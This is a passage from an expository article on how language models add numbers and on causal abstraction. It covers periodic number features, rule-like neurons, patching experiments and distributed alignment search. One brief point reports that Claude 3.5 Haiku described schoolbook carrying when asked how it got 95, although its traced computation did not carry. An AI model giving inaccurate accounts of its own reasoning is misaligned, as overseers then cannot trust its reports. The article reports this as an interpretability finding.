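The 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because even the closest directions in Llama overlapped only modestly with the periodic features. The average overlap was 13%, where 100% is complete overlap, compared with 2.6% in Gemma. Gemma and Qwen3-4B also write their answers one digit at a time, so they may organise the computation differently from Llama. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found vectors in Qwen3-4B arranged by output digit and carry when the model added ten-digit numbers.

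Periodic number vectors themselves are much more widespread. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all of them represent numbers with the same set of dominant frequencies. In six models, probes that assume a wave-like structure could usually identify a number with more than 90% accuracy, even in ordinary sentences. These results extend the first step of the geometric account beyond the original three models, but they don't show that the models add by combining angles.

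### When training produces periodic features

Many models represent numbers periodically, but Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that some of this periodicity has a simpler source than usefulness for arithmetic. They found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system trained on natural text that they examined, including simple word embeddings that predate large language models. The same waves appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

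They therefore also tested whether a linear probe could sort the vectors by remainder, for example by last digit. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the last-digit probe scored 85 on a Transformer with about 300 million parameters. It scored around 0 on an LSTM (an older kind of network) trained on the same text, although the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger.

A simple example from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each number $n$ by a single value:

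$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod 10)+B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and produces a wave with period 10. The second depends on how many complete tens the number contains. If $B$ is small, all numbers that end in 2 lie close together, and a linear probe can easily pick them out. If $B$ is large, the wave is just as strong, but 2, 12 and 22 lie far apart with other numbers between them, and the probe does little better than chance.

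Fu and colleagues then changed the training data to see what makes the remainders readable. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the probe fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the probe scored 29 for the last digit. It scored 41 when the model was limited to two tokens of context and 72 with 64 tokens. So a model learns usable periodic features partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The architecture and the training algorithm also made a difference.

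A Fourier transform is weak evidence by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark started with one, then used patching experiments to test the stronger claim that the periodic features change the answer. Probes suggest that the helix formula is incomplete. A probe can recover a number's remainder after division by 3 almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B's number vectors, but 3 is not one of the formula's periods.

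A second way to acquire these features is to learn long addition. Fu and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on nothing but sums. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into blocks of up to three digits. To produce one block of the answer, the model must add two blocks and a possible carry, then drop any thousands:

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, either 0 or 1. The model thus has to learn a sum that wraps around, which is exactly what circles are good for. Every such model developed clear periodic features and nearly perfect probes for periods of 2, 5 and 10.

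When both numbers and their sum fitted into single tokens, the results depended on the training algorithm and the random starting point. One training algorithm produced waves with periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With another, the model learned to solve new sums in one run but never did in the second. In another experiment, on six-digit addition, periodic features appeared when the tokenizer split the numbers into blocks but not when it kept most numbers whole.

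This is because single-token sums never wrap around. If no sum exceeds 999, circles with periods of 1,000 and 1,111 both give the right answers. Neither period suits the task better, and the task does not require circles at all.

The sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied are all of this kind. But GPT-J learned from general text, not just from such sums. General text can produce usable circles before a model is any good at arithmetic, and a model that already has circles may well use them to add. Still, solving "18 + 4 =" does not require circles, and the model could use other methods alongside them. In the post that accompanies their paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark say that language models probably use several addition algorithms coupled together.

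## How rule-like neurons can carry out the geometric sum

A single neuron can fit both accounts because applying a threshold to a wave produces a rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves. Nikankin and colleagues studied the activations after the nonlinear function, which works roughly like a threshold. School trigonometry is enough to connect the two descriptions.

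### From a wave to a rule

Write $s=a+b$ for the sum. Suppose a neuron's input is a single wave that peaks at some number $d$ and repeats with period $T$, and the neuron is active only where the wave is above 0.9:

$$h_d(s)=\max\left(0,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-d)}{T}-0.9\right)$$

If $T=10$ and $d=2$, a sum of 22 gives a cosine of 1 and the neuron is active. A sum of 21 or 23 gives a cosine of 0.81 and the neuron is inactive. The neuron is therefore active when the sum is 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on, so it follows the rule "the sum ends in 2".

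Now take $T=100$ and $d=22$. A step of one in the sum is only 3.6 degrees on this circle, so the cosine falls slowly. Seven steps from the peak it is still 0.905, and at eight steps it is 0.876. The neuron is active for sums from 15 to 29, then again from 115 to 129. On two-digit sums it looks like a range rule. The same threshold gives a different kind of rule for each period:

| Period | The neuron is active when the sum |
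|---|---|
| 2 | is even (or odd) |
| 5 | leaves a certain remainder after division by 5 |
| 10 | has a certain last digit |
| 20 | is within 1 of $d$, up to multiples of 20 |
| 50 | is within 3 of $d$, up to multiples of 50 |
| 100 | is within 7 of $d$, up to multiples of 100 |

A neuron can get a label from Nikankin and colleagues' procedure even without a sharp threshold. With a threshold of 0, the neuron for $T=10$ and $d=2$ is active for every sum that ends in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, but it is most active for sums that end in 2. The procedure counts the prompts that fit a rule and checks only that many of the neuron's strongest prompts. If the neuron's output vector also promotes numbers ending in 2, the procedure would label it "the sum ends in 2". The label therefore does not show whether the neuron's activation follows a sharp rule or a smooth wave.

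### From many rules to one angle

Next, take ten neurons with period 10, one for each last digit. Let each neuron's output vector point at its own digit on the circle, so that the neuron for 2 writes a vector at 72 degrees and the neuron for 3 writes one at 108 degrees. Together they contribute

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}h_d(s)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi d/10)\\ \sin(2\pi d/10)\end{pmatrix}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, only one neuron is active for each sum, and the total points at the right digit. At 0.4, a sum of 22 activates the neurons for 1, 2 and 3, with activations of 0.41, 0.60 and 0.41. The neurons for 1 and 3 shift the total by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it still points at exactly 72 degrees. Without the neuron for 3, it would lean about 14 degrees towards 1. The total points at the right digit at any threshold that leaves some neurons active, because the ten peaks are evenly spaced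 and each neuron responds in the same way on both sides of its peak.

Each of these neurons follows a rule, and their combined output is the position of the sum $s$ on a circle. But all of them respond to $s$, so something must already have computed it. They resemble GPT-J's neurons from layer 19 onwards, whose inputs depend mainly on the sum. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 mostly receive waves in $a$ and $b$ separately.

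A neuron can also use a threshold to combine conditions on $a$ and $b$. Suppose its input adds a wave that peaks when $a$ ends in 8 to a wave that peaks when $b$ ends in 4. The total reaches 2 only when both conditions hold, and the next highest value is 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron is active for 18 + 4 and 38 + 54 but not for 18 + 5. If its output vector points at 2, the last digit of 8 + 4, the neuron works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. A hundred such neurons would cover the whole table.

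Gated neurons, which the Llama models have, can do this with less. Their nonlinear function, SiLU, distorts one of the two numbers that each neuron multiplies, but a second neuron with both signs reversed cancels the distortion:

$$\text{SiLU}(u)\,v+\text{SiLU}(-u)(-v)=u\,v$$

Two gated neurons can therefore multiply $\cos x$ by $\cos y$ exactly, and another two can multiply $\sin x$ by $\sin y$. Subtracting the second product from the first gives $\cos(x+y)$. Four more neurons give $\sin(x+y)$, so eight are enough to add two numbers on one circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this multiplication in GPT-J, which has no gated neurons. This construction shows that a Llama model could carry out the formula in a single layer, though not that any model does so.

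### From the angles to an answer

To produce an answer, the model has to turn these positions into a score for each number. Suppose it compares each possible answer $c$ with the sum on the helix's four circles and gives every circle equal weight:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\cos\tfrac{2\pi(c-s)}{T}$$

For any given token $c$ is fixed, so the model can compute its score as a weighted sum of the circle positions. For 18 + 4, the scores are:

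| Answer | $T=2$ | $T=5$ | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

This example is only an illustration. In GPT-J, for example, the circles have unequal weights because those with longer periods tend to be larger. But the scores show what each circle contributes. With the longest circle alone, 23 would score 0.998, making it almost impossible to tell from 22. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise explains that small networks trained on modular addition use several circles at once because, on a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours.

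The short circles rule out 23 but not 32, which trails by only 0.19. A slight disturbance could therefore produce an answer off by 10, GPT-J's most common kind of numerical mistake. The illustration gives 12 the same score as 32, but GPT-J more often answers too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its logits almost always slope downwards as the numbers get larger, which favours the smaller answer.

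Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of mistakes in Llama3-8B also suggests that small differences in the strength of neurons' effects matter. They compared 50 arithmetic prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more neurons with matching rules, on average, but those neurons together raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less.

Only the helix's linear part distinguishes 22 from 122, so no choice of weights can break the tie between them. Suppose the model uses that part by subtracting $0.0001\,(c-s)^2$ from each score. The answer 122 then loses 1 point, while 32 loses only 0.01. A weighted sum is still enough to compute this, because $c$ times $s$ is the only term that involves both numbers, and the $s^2$ term is the same for every answer. A circle with a longer period would also break the tie. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's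 neurons promote answers with a period of 200, and 22 and 122 are on opposite sides of a circle with that period.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues found a group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work much like this. They first searched for a small subspace that carries the sum at the last token, just after layer 18. Swapping the values in 16 directions between two addition prompts made the model give the other prompt's answer in 96.6% of test cases. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors overlap strongly with this subspace. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold.

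As the sum increases, the average activation of each of these neurons rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output vector points mainly into the plane for the same period. Part of this follows from how the researchers chose the neurons. They selected them by their outputs, and the subspace overlaps with those planes. But they didn't look at when the neurons are active, so the selection doesn't force a neuron that writes to the circle with period 5 to respond with a period of 5 as well.

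To see how much the model depends on these neurons, Feucht and colleagues set their activations to zero. In a second test they kept the 28 and set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. They did the same for three tasks that involve adding on a cycle, such as finding the month six months after August. These are the accuracies, with the cyclic tasks limited to one cycle:

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 |
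|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |

So the 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. The rest of the network was intact in both tests, and the neurons still need earlier layers to bring in the two numbers and later layers to turn the result into an answer. Reversing the sign of the 28 activations did even more harm than removing them, and left addition at 3.0%. Reversing a vector on a circle rotates it by half a turn, so the later layers would receive a definite but wrong position.

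The researchers show how the outputs combine in a prompt that asks for the time four hours after 18:00. For each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, they drew each neuron's output vector as an arrow in that period's plane, scaled by the neuron's activation. In each plane, the arrows add up to one that points roughly at 22. The period-5 group has six neurons, fewer than the eight that the exact formula needs, so Llama must compute the sum for this period differently or more approximately.

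In the hours task, one of these six gated neurons combines the two numbers by multiplying its two inputs. One input is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Feucht and colleagues find that, by their measure, 17 of the 28 neurons have one input for each number in this task. They suggest that this lets the model use the gate's multiplication to combine information from two separate subspaces.

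In ordinary addition, however, both inputs of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers. The researchers also had trouble separating the two numbers just before this step, where swapping one of them between addition prompts worked only 62% to 64% of the time, compared with at least 93% in the cyclic tasks. The evidence for the multiplication is therefore clearest in questions about the time, and it is less clear what happens in "18 + 4 =".

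The two neurons with period 2 are the easiest to compare with the worked example. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum. The other is active only when two even numbers give an even sum, so its rule is narrower than "the sum is even". When the researchers removed just these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Removing the circle with period 2 has the same effect in the worked example, where 22's lead over 23 shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88, while its lead over 32 stays at 0.19.

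Adding Llama's extra circles, with periods 20 and 50, to the worked example widens the gap between the scores of the correct answer and answers that are off by 10. The correct answer, 22, now scores 6, while 32 scores only 3.12 and no other number below 100 scores more than 3.5. The wider gap might help explain why Llama adds more accurately than GPT-J, but nobody has tested this.

### Moving sums between months and numbers

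If the 28 neurons compute an ordinary sum in every task, a sum taken from one task should work in another. Feucht and colleagues took the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" and patched it into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. It gave the month matching the patched sum about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made "14" more likely but never made a month name more likely.

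It also made "114" more likely, sometimes more likely than the other answer. The researchers call this an echo. They suggest that calculations with months never require the hundreds, because the sums are always small. Two neurons with period 100 matter in their addition task but not in the cyclic ones.

The echo resembles the tie between 22 and 122. The shorter periods explain why the distance is exactly 100. If the patch carried over only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, we would expect echoes at 24, 34 and every ten after that. Periods 20 and 50 rule those out, because 100 is the smallest number that both of them divide. The missing circle with period 100 does not explain the echo, since 14 and 114 have the same position on that circle too. The patch fails to carry over whatever normally separates 14 from 114, such as a linear part or a longer circle.

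Weekdays fit less well. When the researchers patched from weekdays into addition, the sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. When they set the circle positions directly, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays and are confident only that it uses the same neurons for them.

### Digits and lookup tables

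Circles are not the only way to organise rule-like neurons. They could also be pieces of a digit-by-digit procedure, as Baeumel and colleagues suggest.

For the last two digits, this description differs from the circles mostly in wording. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit. The rule "the tens digit is 2" can also be written as a wave with a threshold. A neuron with period 100, a peak at 24.5 and a threshold of 0.95 is active for exactly 20 to 29, 120 to 129, and so on.

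The two descriptions treat carrying differently. To add 18 and 4, a digit procedure has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, whereas on a circle with period 100, 18 hundredths of a turn plus 4 hundredths makes 22 hundredths without a carry.

Baeumel and colleagues' test of carrying bears on this difference. In one example, they patched the units group from "347 + 415 =" (762) into "347 + 231 =" (578). If this moved the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 to the position of 2 and left the longer circles at 78, the answer should tend towards 582, because 82 is the closest number to 78 that ends in 2. Instead, the probability of 572 increased much more than that of 582, as one would expect if the model stores the tens as a separate digit. But the researchers selected their groups by sensitivity to digits, not by period, and the groups are large, so the patch may also have moved some of the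 longer circles.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, when they studied how it adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million units called features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced how these features, rather than the neurons themselves, influenced one another on a given prompt.

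The model reached the answer by two paths. One was approximate, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding into one for a sum near 92. The other computed only the last digit, but exactly, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feeding into one for "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method never has to carry. As long as the estimate is off by no more than 4, the last digit determines the answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including the carried 1.

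Lindsey and colleagues call features like "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" lookup-table features. These features match the neuron with a threshold of 1.9 in the derivation above, so the path that contains them could be one entry in a table or one part of a sum on a circle with period 10. The approximate path has the same function as the long circle or the linear part.

The same lookup feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, wherever the next number depended on adding a 6 and a 9. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

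That intervention changed the original model's output, which is good evidence that the feature corresponds to something real. It is less certain that the model's own parts divide up the way the features do, because the replacement only approximates the original. The researchers say their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### What the translation leaves out

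The translation covers some neurons better than others. Nikankin and colleagues could not assign a rule to 9% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B, and the unassigned neurons they inspected by hand had no clear pattern. In GPT-J, inputs computed from waves preserved only about 75% of the performance. The waves fit the most important neurons best, but the lost quarter of the performance still needs another explanation.

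Some of the labelled neurons don't fit either. Nikankin and colleagues used sums of up to 600, and over that range a neuron with period 100 is active in about six bands. No single band would contain more than about a third of the neuron's strongest prompts, but a label requires 60%. Yet they found neurons for a single range, such as sums from 240 to 270. Such a neuron needs a longer period, a contribution from the linear part, or an output vector that favours only one of the bands. Another of their rules, that the two operands are equal, depends on the difference between the numbers, and no circle for the sum represents that difference.

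When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new mistakes occurred when both numbers were large. They think their threshold may have excluded some neurons with longer periods. Setting the circles directly usually succeeded on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January".

The translation does not extend easily to the other operations either. Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons, although subtraction could use the same circles by turning them backwards. The two operations shared between 9% and 20% of the 100 neurons most sensitive to each digit position. Nikankin and colleagues report that, for each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to that operation. Multiplying two numbers does not amount to adding their angles, so rule-like neurons for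 multiplication would need a different derivation. Division may be a special case. Naganna and colleagues found that the rules its neurons follow were less consistent across formats, probably because whole-number quotients are fewer and less varied.

### Are the rules arranged?

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an "unordered combination" of rules. That description is compatible with an algorithm that adds vectors, because vectors give the same total in any order. The disagreement is about whether the rules are systematically arranged.

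A bag of rules needs very little arrangement. "The sum is between 20 and 29" and "the sum ends in 2" together leave only 22, and any large enough collection of correct rules will leave only the right answer. A sum on a circle needs more arrangement, because the neurons must share a few periods, each neuron's output must point to the angle where that neuron is most active, and their peaks must be spread around the circle so that the sideways parts of their outputs cancel.

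The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B meet the first condition. They seem to meet the other two at least approximately, since their arrows add up to roughly the right position. Nikankin and colleagues sorted a far larger set of neurons by rule, but did not compare where each neuron peaks with the angle at which it writes. Their neurons come from Llama3-8B, so one cannot match them individually to the 28 neurons here.

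How much this matters also depends on the meaning of "heuristic". Nikankin and colleagues identify heuristics from the activation patterns of neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* instead defines them by the structure of the task, independently of a model's internals. By that definition, a model made entirely of rule-like neurons could still use an exact method if the neurons together compute the exact quantity.

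Removing single neurons could help distinguish the two possibilities. If the network uses a bag of rules, removing a neuron for "the sum ends in 3" should have little effect on sums that end in 2. If the neurons form a circle and also respond to neighbouring digits, removing that neuron should push those sums towards 1, as in the example with ten neurons. Removing the two parity neurons does not distinguish the possibilities, since both predict more answers with the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations are more informative, because removing the neurons for one rule also reduced accuracy somewhat on prompts that did not fit the rule. But they averaged over all such prompts, so their result does not show whether accuracy fell more on sums with a neighbouring last digit than on the rest.

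## Causal abstraction: when a network implements an algorithm

Column addition and the Clock algorithm both turn 18 and 4 into 22, so correct answers cannot show which of them a network uses, if it uses either. Their intermediate steps differ, since column addition carries a 1 and the Clock algorithm has no carry. Changing that 1 to a 0 would change column addition's answer to 12. According to the theory of *causal abstraction*, an algorithm describes a network only if it also predicts the effects of changing intermediate values like this one.

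Beckers and Halpern worked out the main definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapted them to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can compute all the values in order, starting from the inputs. This is called running the model, and $\text{Run}(M)$ is the full list of values that result from running model $M$.

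Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small example. Somebody sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. Psychologists use this task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. One algorithm for it has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each either 0 or 1, and three further variables:

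$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

The brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$ and $C=0$, meaning "not alike".

An *intervention* replaces the function of one or more variables with a constant and leaves the other functions alone. If we set $B_1$ to 0 on the same input, $C$ becomes 1, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ now agree. The inputs don't change, so the first pair still matches even though $B_1$ is 0.

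A neural network is a causal model too. Its activations are the variables, and its weights determine the functions that relate them. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on how two causal models relate, the detailed network and the simpler algorithm.

### The central condition

Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the comparison covers,

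$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i$ | an intervention on the network, such as setting two neurons to 1 and 0 |
| $L_i$ | the network after that intervention |
| $\tau$ | the *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables |
| $\omega(i)$ | the matching intervention on the algorithm, such as setting $B_1$ to 0 |
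| $H_{\omega(i)}$ | the algorithm after the matching intervention |

On the left, we change the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values for all of the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones.

Some interventions have no counterpart in the simpler model. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters and two advertisements that might influence them. A simpler model replaces the voters with three groups and keeps only the number of votes from each. Both models can predict the effect of running the first advertisement. But the simpler model cannot represent an intervention that makes voter 3 vote yes, so the condition does not apply to that intervention.

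If the comparison covers too few interventions, very different models can pass it. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, one model has a variable $X_2$ that copies $X_1$, and the only allowed intervention is to set $X_1$. In the other model, the two variables are independent, and the only allowed intervention is to set both to the same value. After any allowed intervention, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal in both models, so each model counts as a simplification of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in only one of them.

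The trick is to pair "set $X_1$" in one model with "set both" in the other. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. Here $\tau$ leaves all values unchanged, so "set $X_1$ to 0" in one model can only correspond to "set $X_1$ to 0" in the other. Under that intervention, $X_2$ becomes 0 in the first model but not necessarily in the second, so the models don't match.

### Ignoring detail and changing variables

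In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of variables in the network, and some network variables may have no counterpart. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can always get from the network to the algorithm by dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Each operation discards information, which is harmless only if that information makes no difference to the rest of the model. For example, one cannot replace three variables with their total if two settings with the same total lead to different outcomes.

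A *translation* expresses the same state in new variables without discarding anything, so one can always convert back. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, we can treat these as the coordinates of a point and describe the same point with tilted axes. Each new coordinate combines both activations. A description in terms of directions is a translation, in this sense, of a description in terms of neurons.

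Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two by defining a network as implementing an algorithm if the network's state can be translated into new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. They leave open which translations to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if every translation is allowed, almost any network counts as implementing any algorithm.

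### One intervention in a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard also built a network by hand that implements the algorithm for comparing pairs. It has four inputs, two hidden layers with four neurons each, and one output neuron. Every neuron outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

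If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If it does not, one of them is 1. Their total, $p=h_1+h_2$, is therefore 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and $q=h_3+h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes $\max(0,p-q)$, $\max(0,q-p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output neuron adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times the other two:

$$y=\max\big(0,\ |p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big)$$

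If exactly one pair matches, $y$ is 0.01; otherwise it is 0. The alignment map sets $B_1$ to 1 if $h_1=h_2$, sets $B_2$ to 1 if $h_3=h_4$, and sets $C$ to 1 if $y$ is 0. It does not use the second hidden layer.

Now take the input (1, 1, 1, 0) again and change $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1 and 0, the values they have when the input is (1, 0, 0, 0):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
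| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output $y$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| Translated into $B_1$, $B_2$, $C$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

For the other route, we translate the intervention into "set $B_1$ to 0", since 1 and 0 are unequal. In the algorithm, this leaves $B_2$ at 0 and makes $C$ equal to 1. Both routes give 0, 0, 1.

Setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 0 and 1 would have had the same effect, because the second layer uses only their total, so the algorithm can leave out which of the two mismatched objects had the larger value. But we cannot use the algorithm to predict what happens if we change $h_1$ and let the input determine $h_2$, because $h_1$ alone does not determine the value of $B_1$. We also cannot use it to predict the effect of changing the second hidden layer.

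The match also fails for activations that never occur naturally. Suppose both pairs match and we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 7. The two values are equal, so $B_1$ is 1 and the algorithm still outputs "alike". But in the network, $p$ is now 14 and $y$ is 0.14, which means "not alike". No input could have produced this state, since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never active together.

### Testing a trained network

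Researchers usually avoid such states by using *interchange interventions*, which are activation patching experiments in which the algorithm predicts the result. They run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the activations that they think encode a variable such as $B_1$. They then put those activations into a run on another input, the *base*. They make the same swap with the value of $B_1$ in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of experiments in which the outputs agree. It is 100% if the algorithm is an exact abstraction.

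To do this, researchers need to know where the network encodes the variable, and in trained networks it is rarely a tidy group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons are

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

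and it answers yes if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ encodes $x_1$. Copying $h_1$ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should then change the answer to yes. But $h_1$ is 0.60 in the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 in the base, which makes 1.54, so the answer is still no.

The guess was wrong, but the network does encode $x_1$. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying the $x_1$ coordinate instead puts the neurons at 0.60 and 1.28. The total is now 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

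*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. The researchers propose an algorithm, choose a layer, and decide how many directions each variable may occupy.
2. For many pairs of base and source, they rotate the layer's activations, swap the chosen directions, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. They adjust the rotation step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
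4. They measure the IIA of the best rotation.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many directions each variable needs, which makes it practical for larger language models such as Alpaca.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network they had trained to compare pairs. In the first hidden layer, the algorithm with both comparisons reached an IIA of 100%. The best result from searching for groups of neurons instead was 60%. An algorithm that stores only the first object scored about 50%, no better than chance. So the network has the structure the algorithm describes, but no search restricted to whole neurons would have found it. They measured these scores on the same examples they used to fit the rotation, which may make the match look somewhat better than it is.

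They also applied DAS to networks with random weights to check whether the search alone could produce a high IIA. In small networks IIA stayed at chance, but it rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high IIA is therefore more convincing when the search had few directions to choose from.

DAS can also seem to find a relation when the network is storing only the items being related. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found directions that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a further search split these directions into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the network was storing the two words separately at that point rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps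 the relation, so the original test could not distinguish the two cases. In the network that compared pairs, the same search could not split the directions, as expected if that network encodes the comparison.

When a network adds 18 and 4, a set of directions that seems to encode the sum, 22, might instead encode 18 and 4 separately, leaving later layers to add them.

### When two descriptions are both exact

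Suppose two algorithms, $H$ and $K$, are both exact abstractions of the same network, and both take its answer to be the token with the highest logit. Then for any intervention $i$ that both of them cover,

$$\text{answer}(H_{\omega_H(i)})=\text{answer}(L_i)=\text{answer}(K_{\omega_K(i)})$$

An exact description has to match what the network does after every intervention it covers. So two exact descriptions must predict the same answer after any intervention that both cover.

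They can still have different intermediate steps, and one may be a simpler version of the other. For example, an algorithm for comparing pairs could keep $B_1$ but compute the answer directly from $B_1$, $A_3$ and $A_4$. This is also an exact abstraction of the hand-built network, but it covers fewer interventions because it has no $B_2$ to set. If a second description correctly simplifies the first and a third correctly simplifies the second, then the third also correctly simplifies the first.

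Alternatively, each description may include something the other leaves out. One algorithm could include only $B_1$ and another only $B_2$. Both would be exact, neither would be a simplification of the other, and they would share no intermediate variables. To predict the effect of setting $B_1$ and $B_2$ together, we would need the fuller algorithm that contains both.

Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, asks when models with different variables agree on the ones they share. His example compares the equation $E=2C$, where $C$ is 0 or 1, with a longer model in which $A=C$, $B=C$ and $E=A+B$. He regards them as equivalent with respect to $C$ and $E$, because setting $C$ has the same effect on $E$ in both. But setting $A$ to 1 and $B$ to 0 in the longer model makes $E$ equal to 1, a value the shorter model never produces.

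Translations allow even greater differences. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for comparing pairs, in which a variable $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Another variable, $D_1$, checks whether the first pair matches, so it has the same value as $B_1$ in the original algorithm on every input. Flipping $B_1$ reverses the answer, but flipping $D_1$ has no effect because nothing depends on it.

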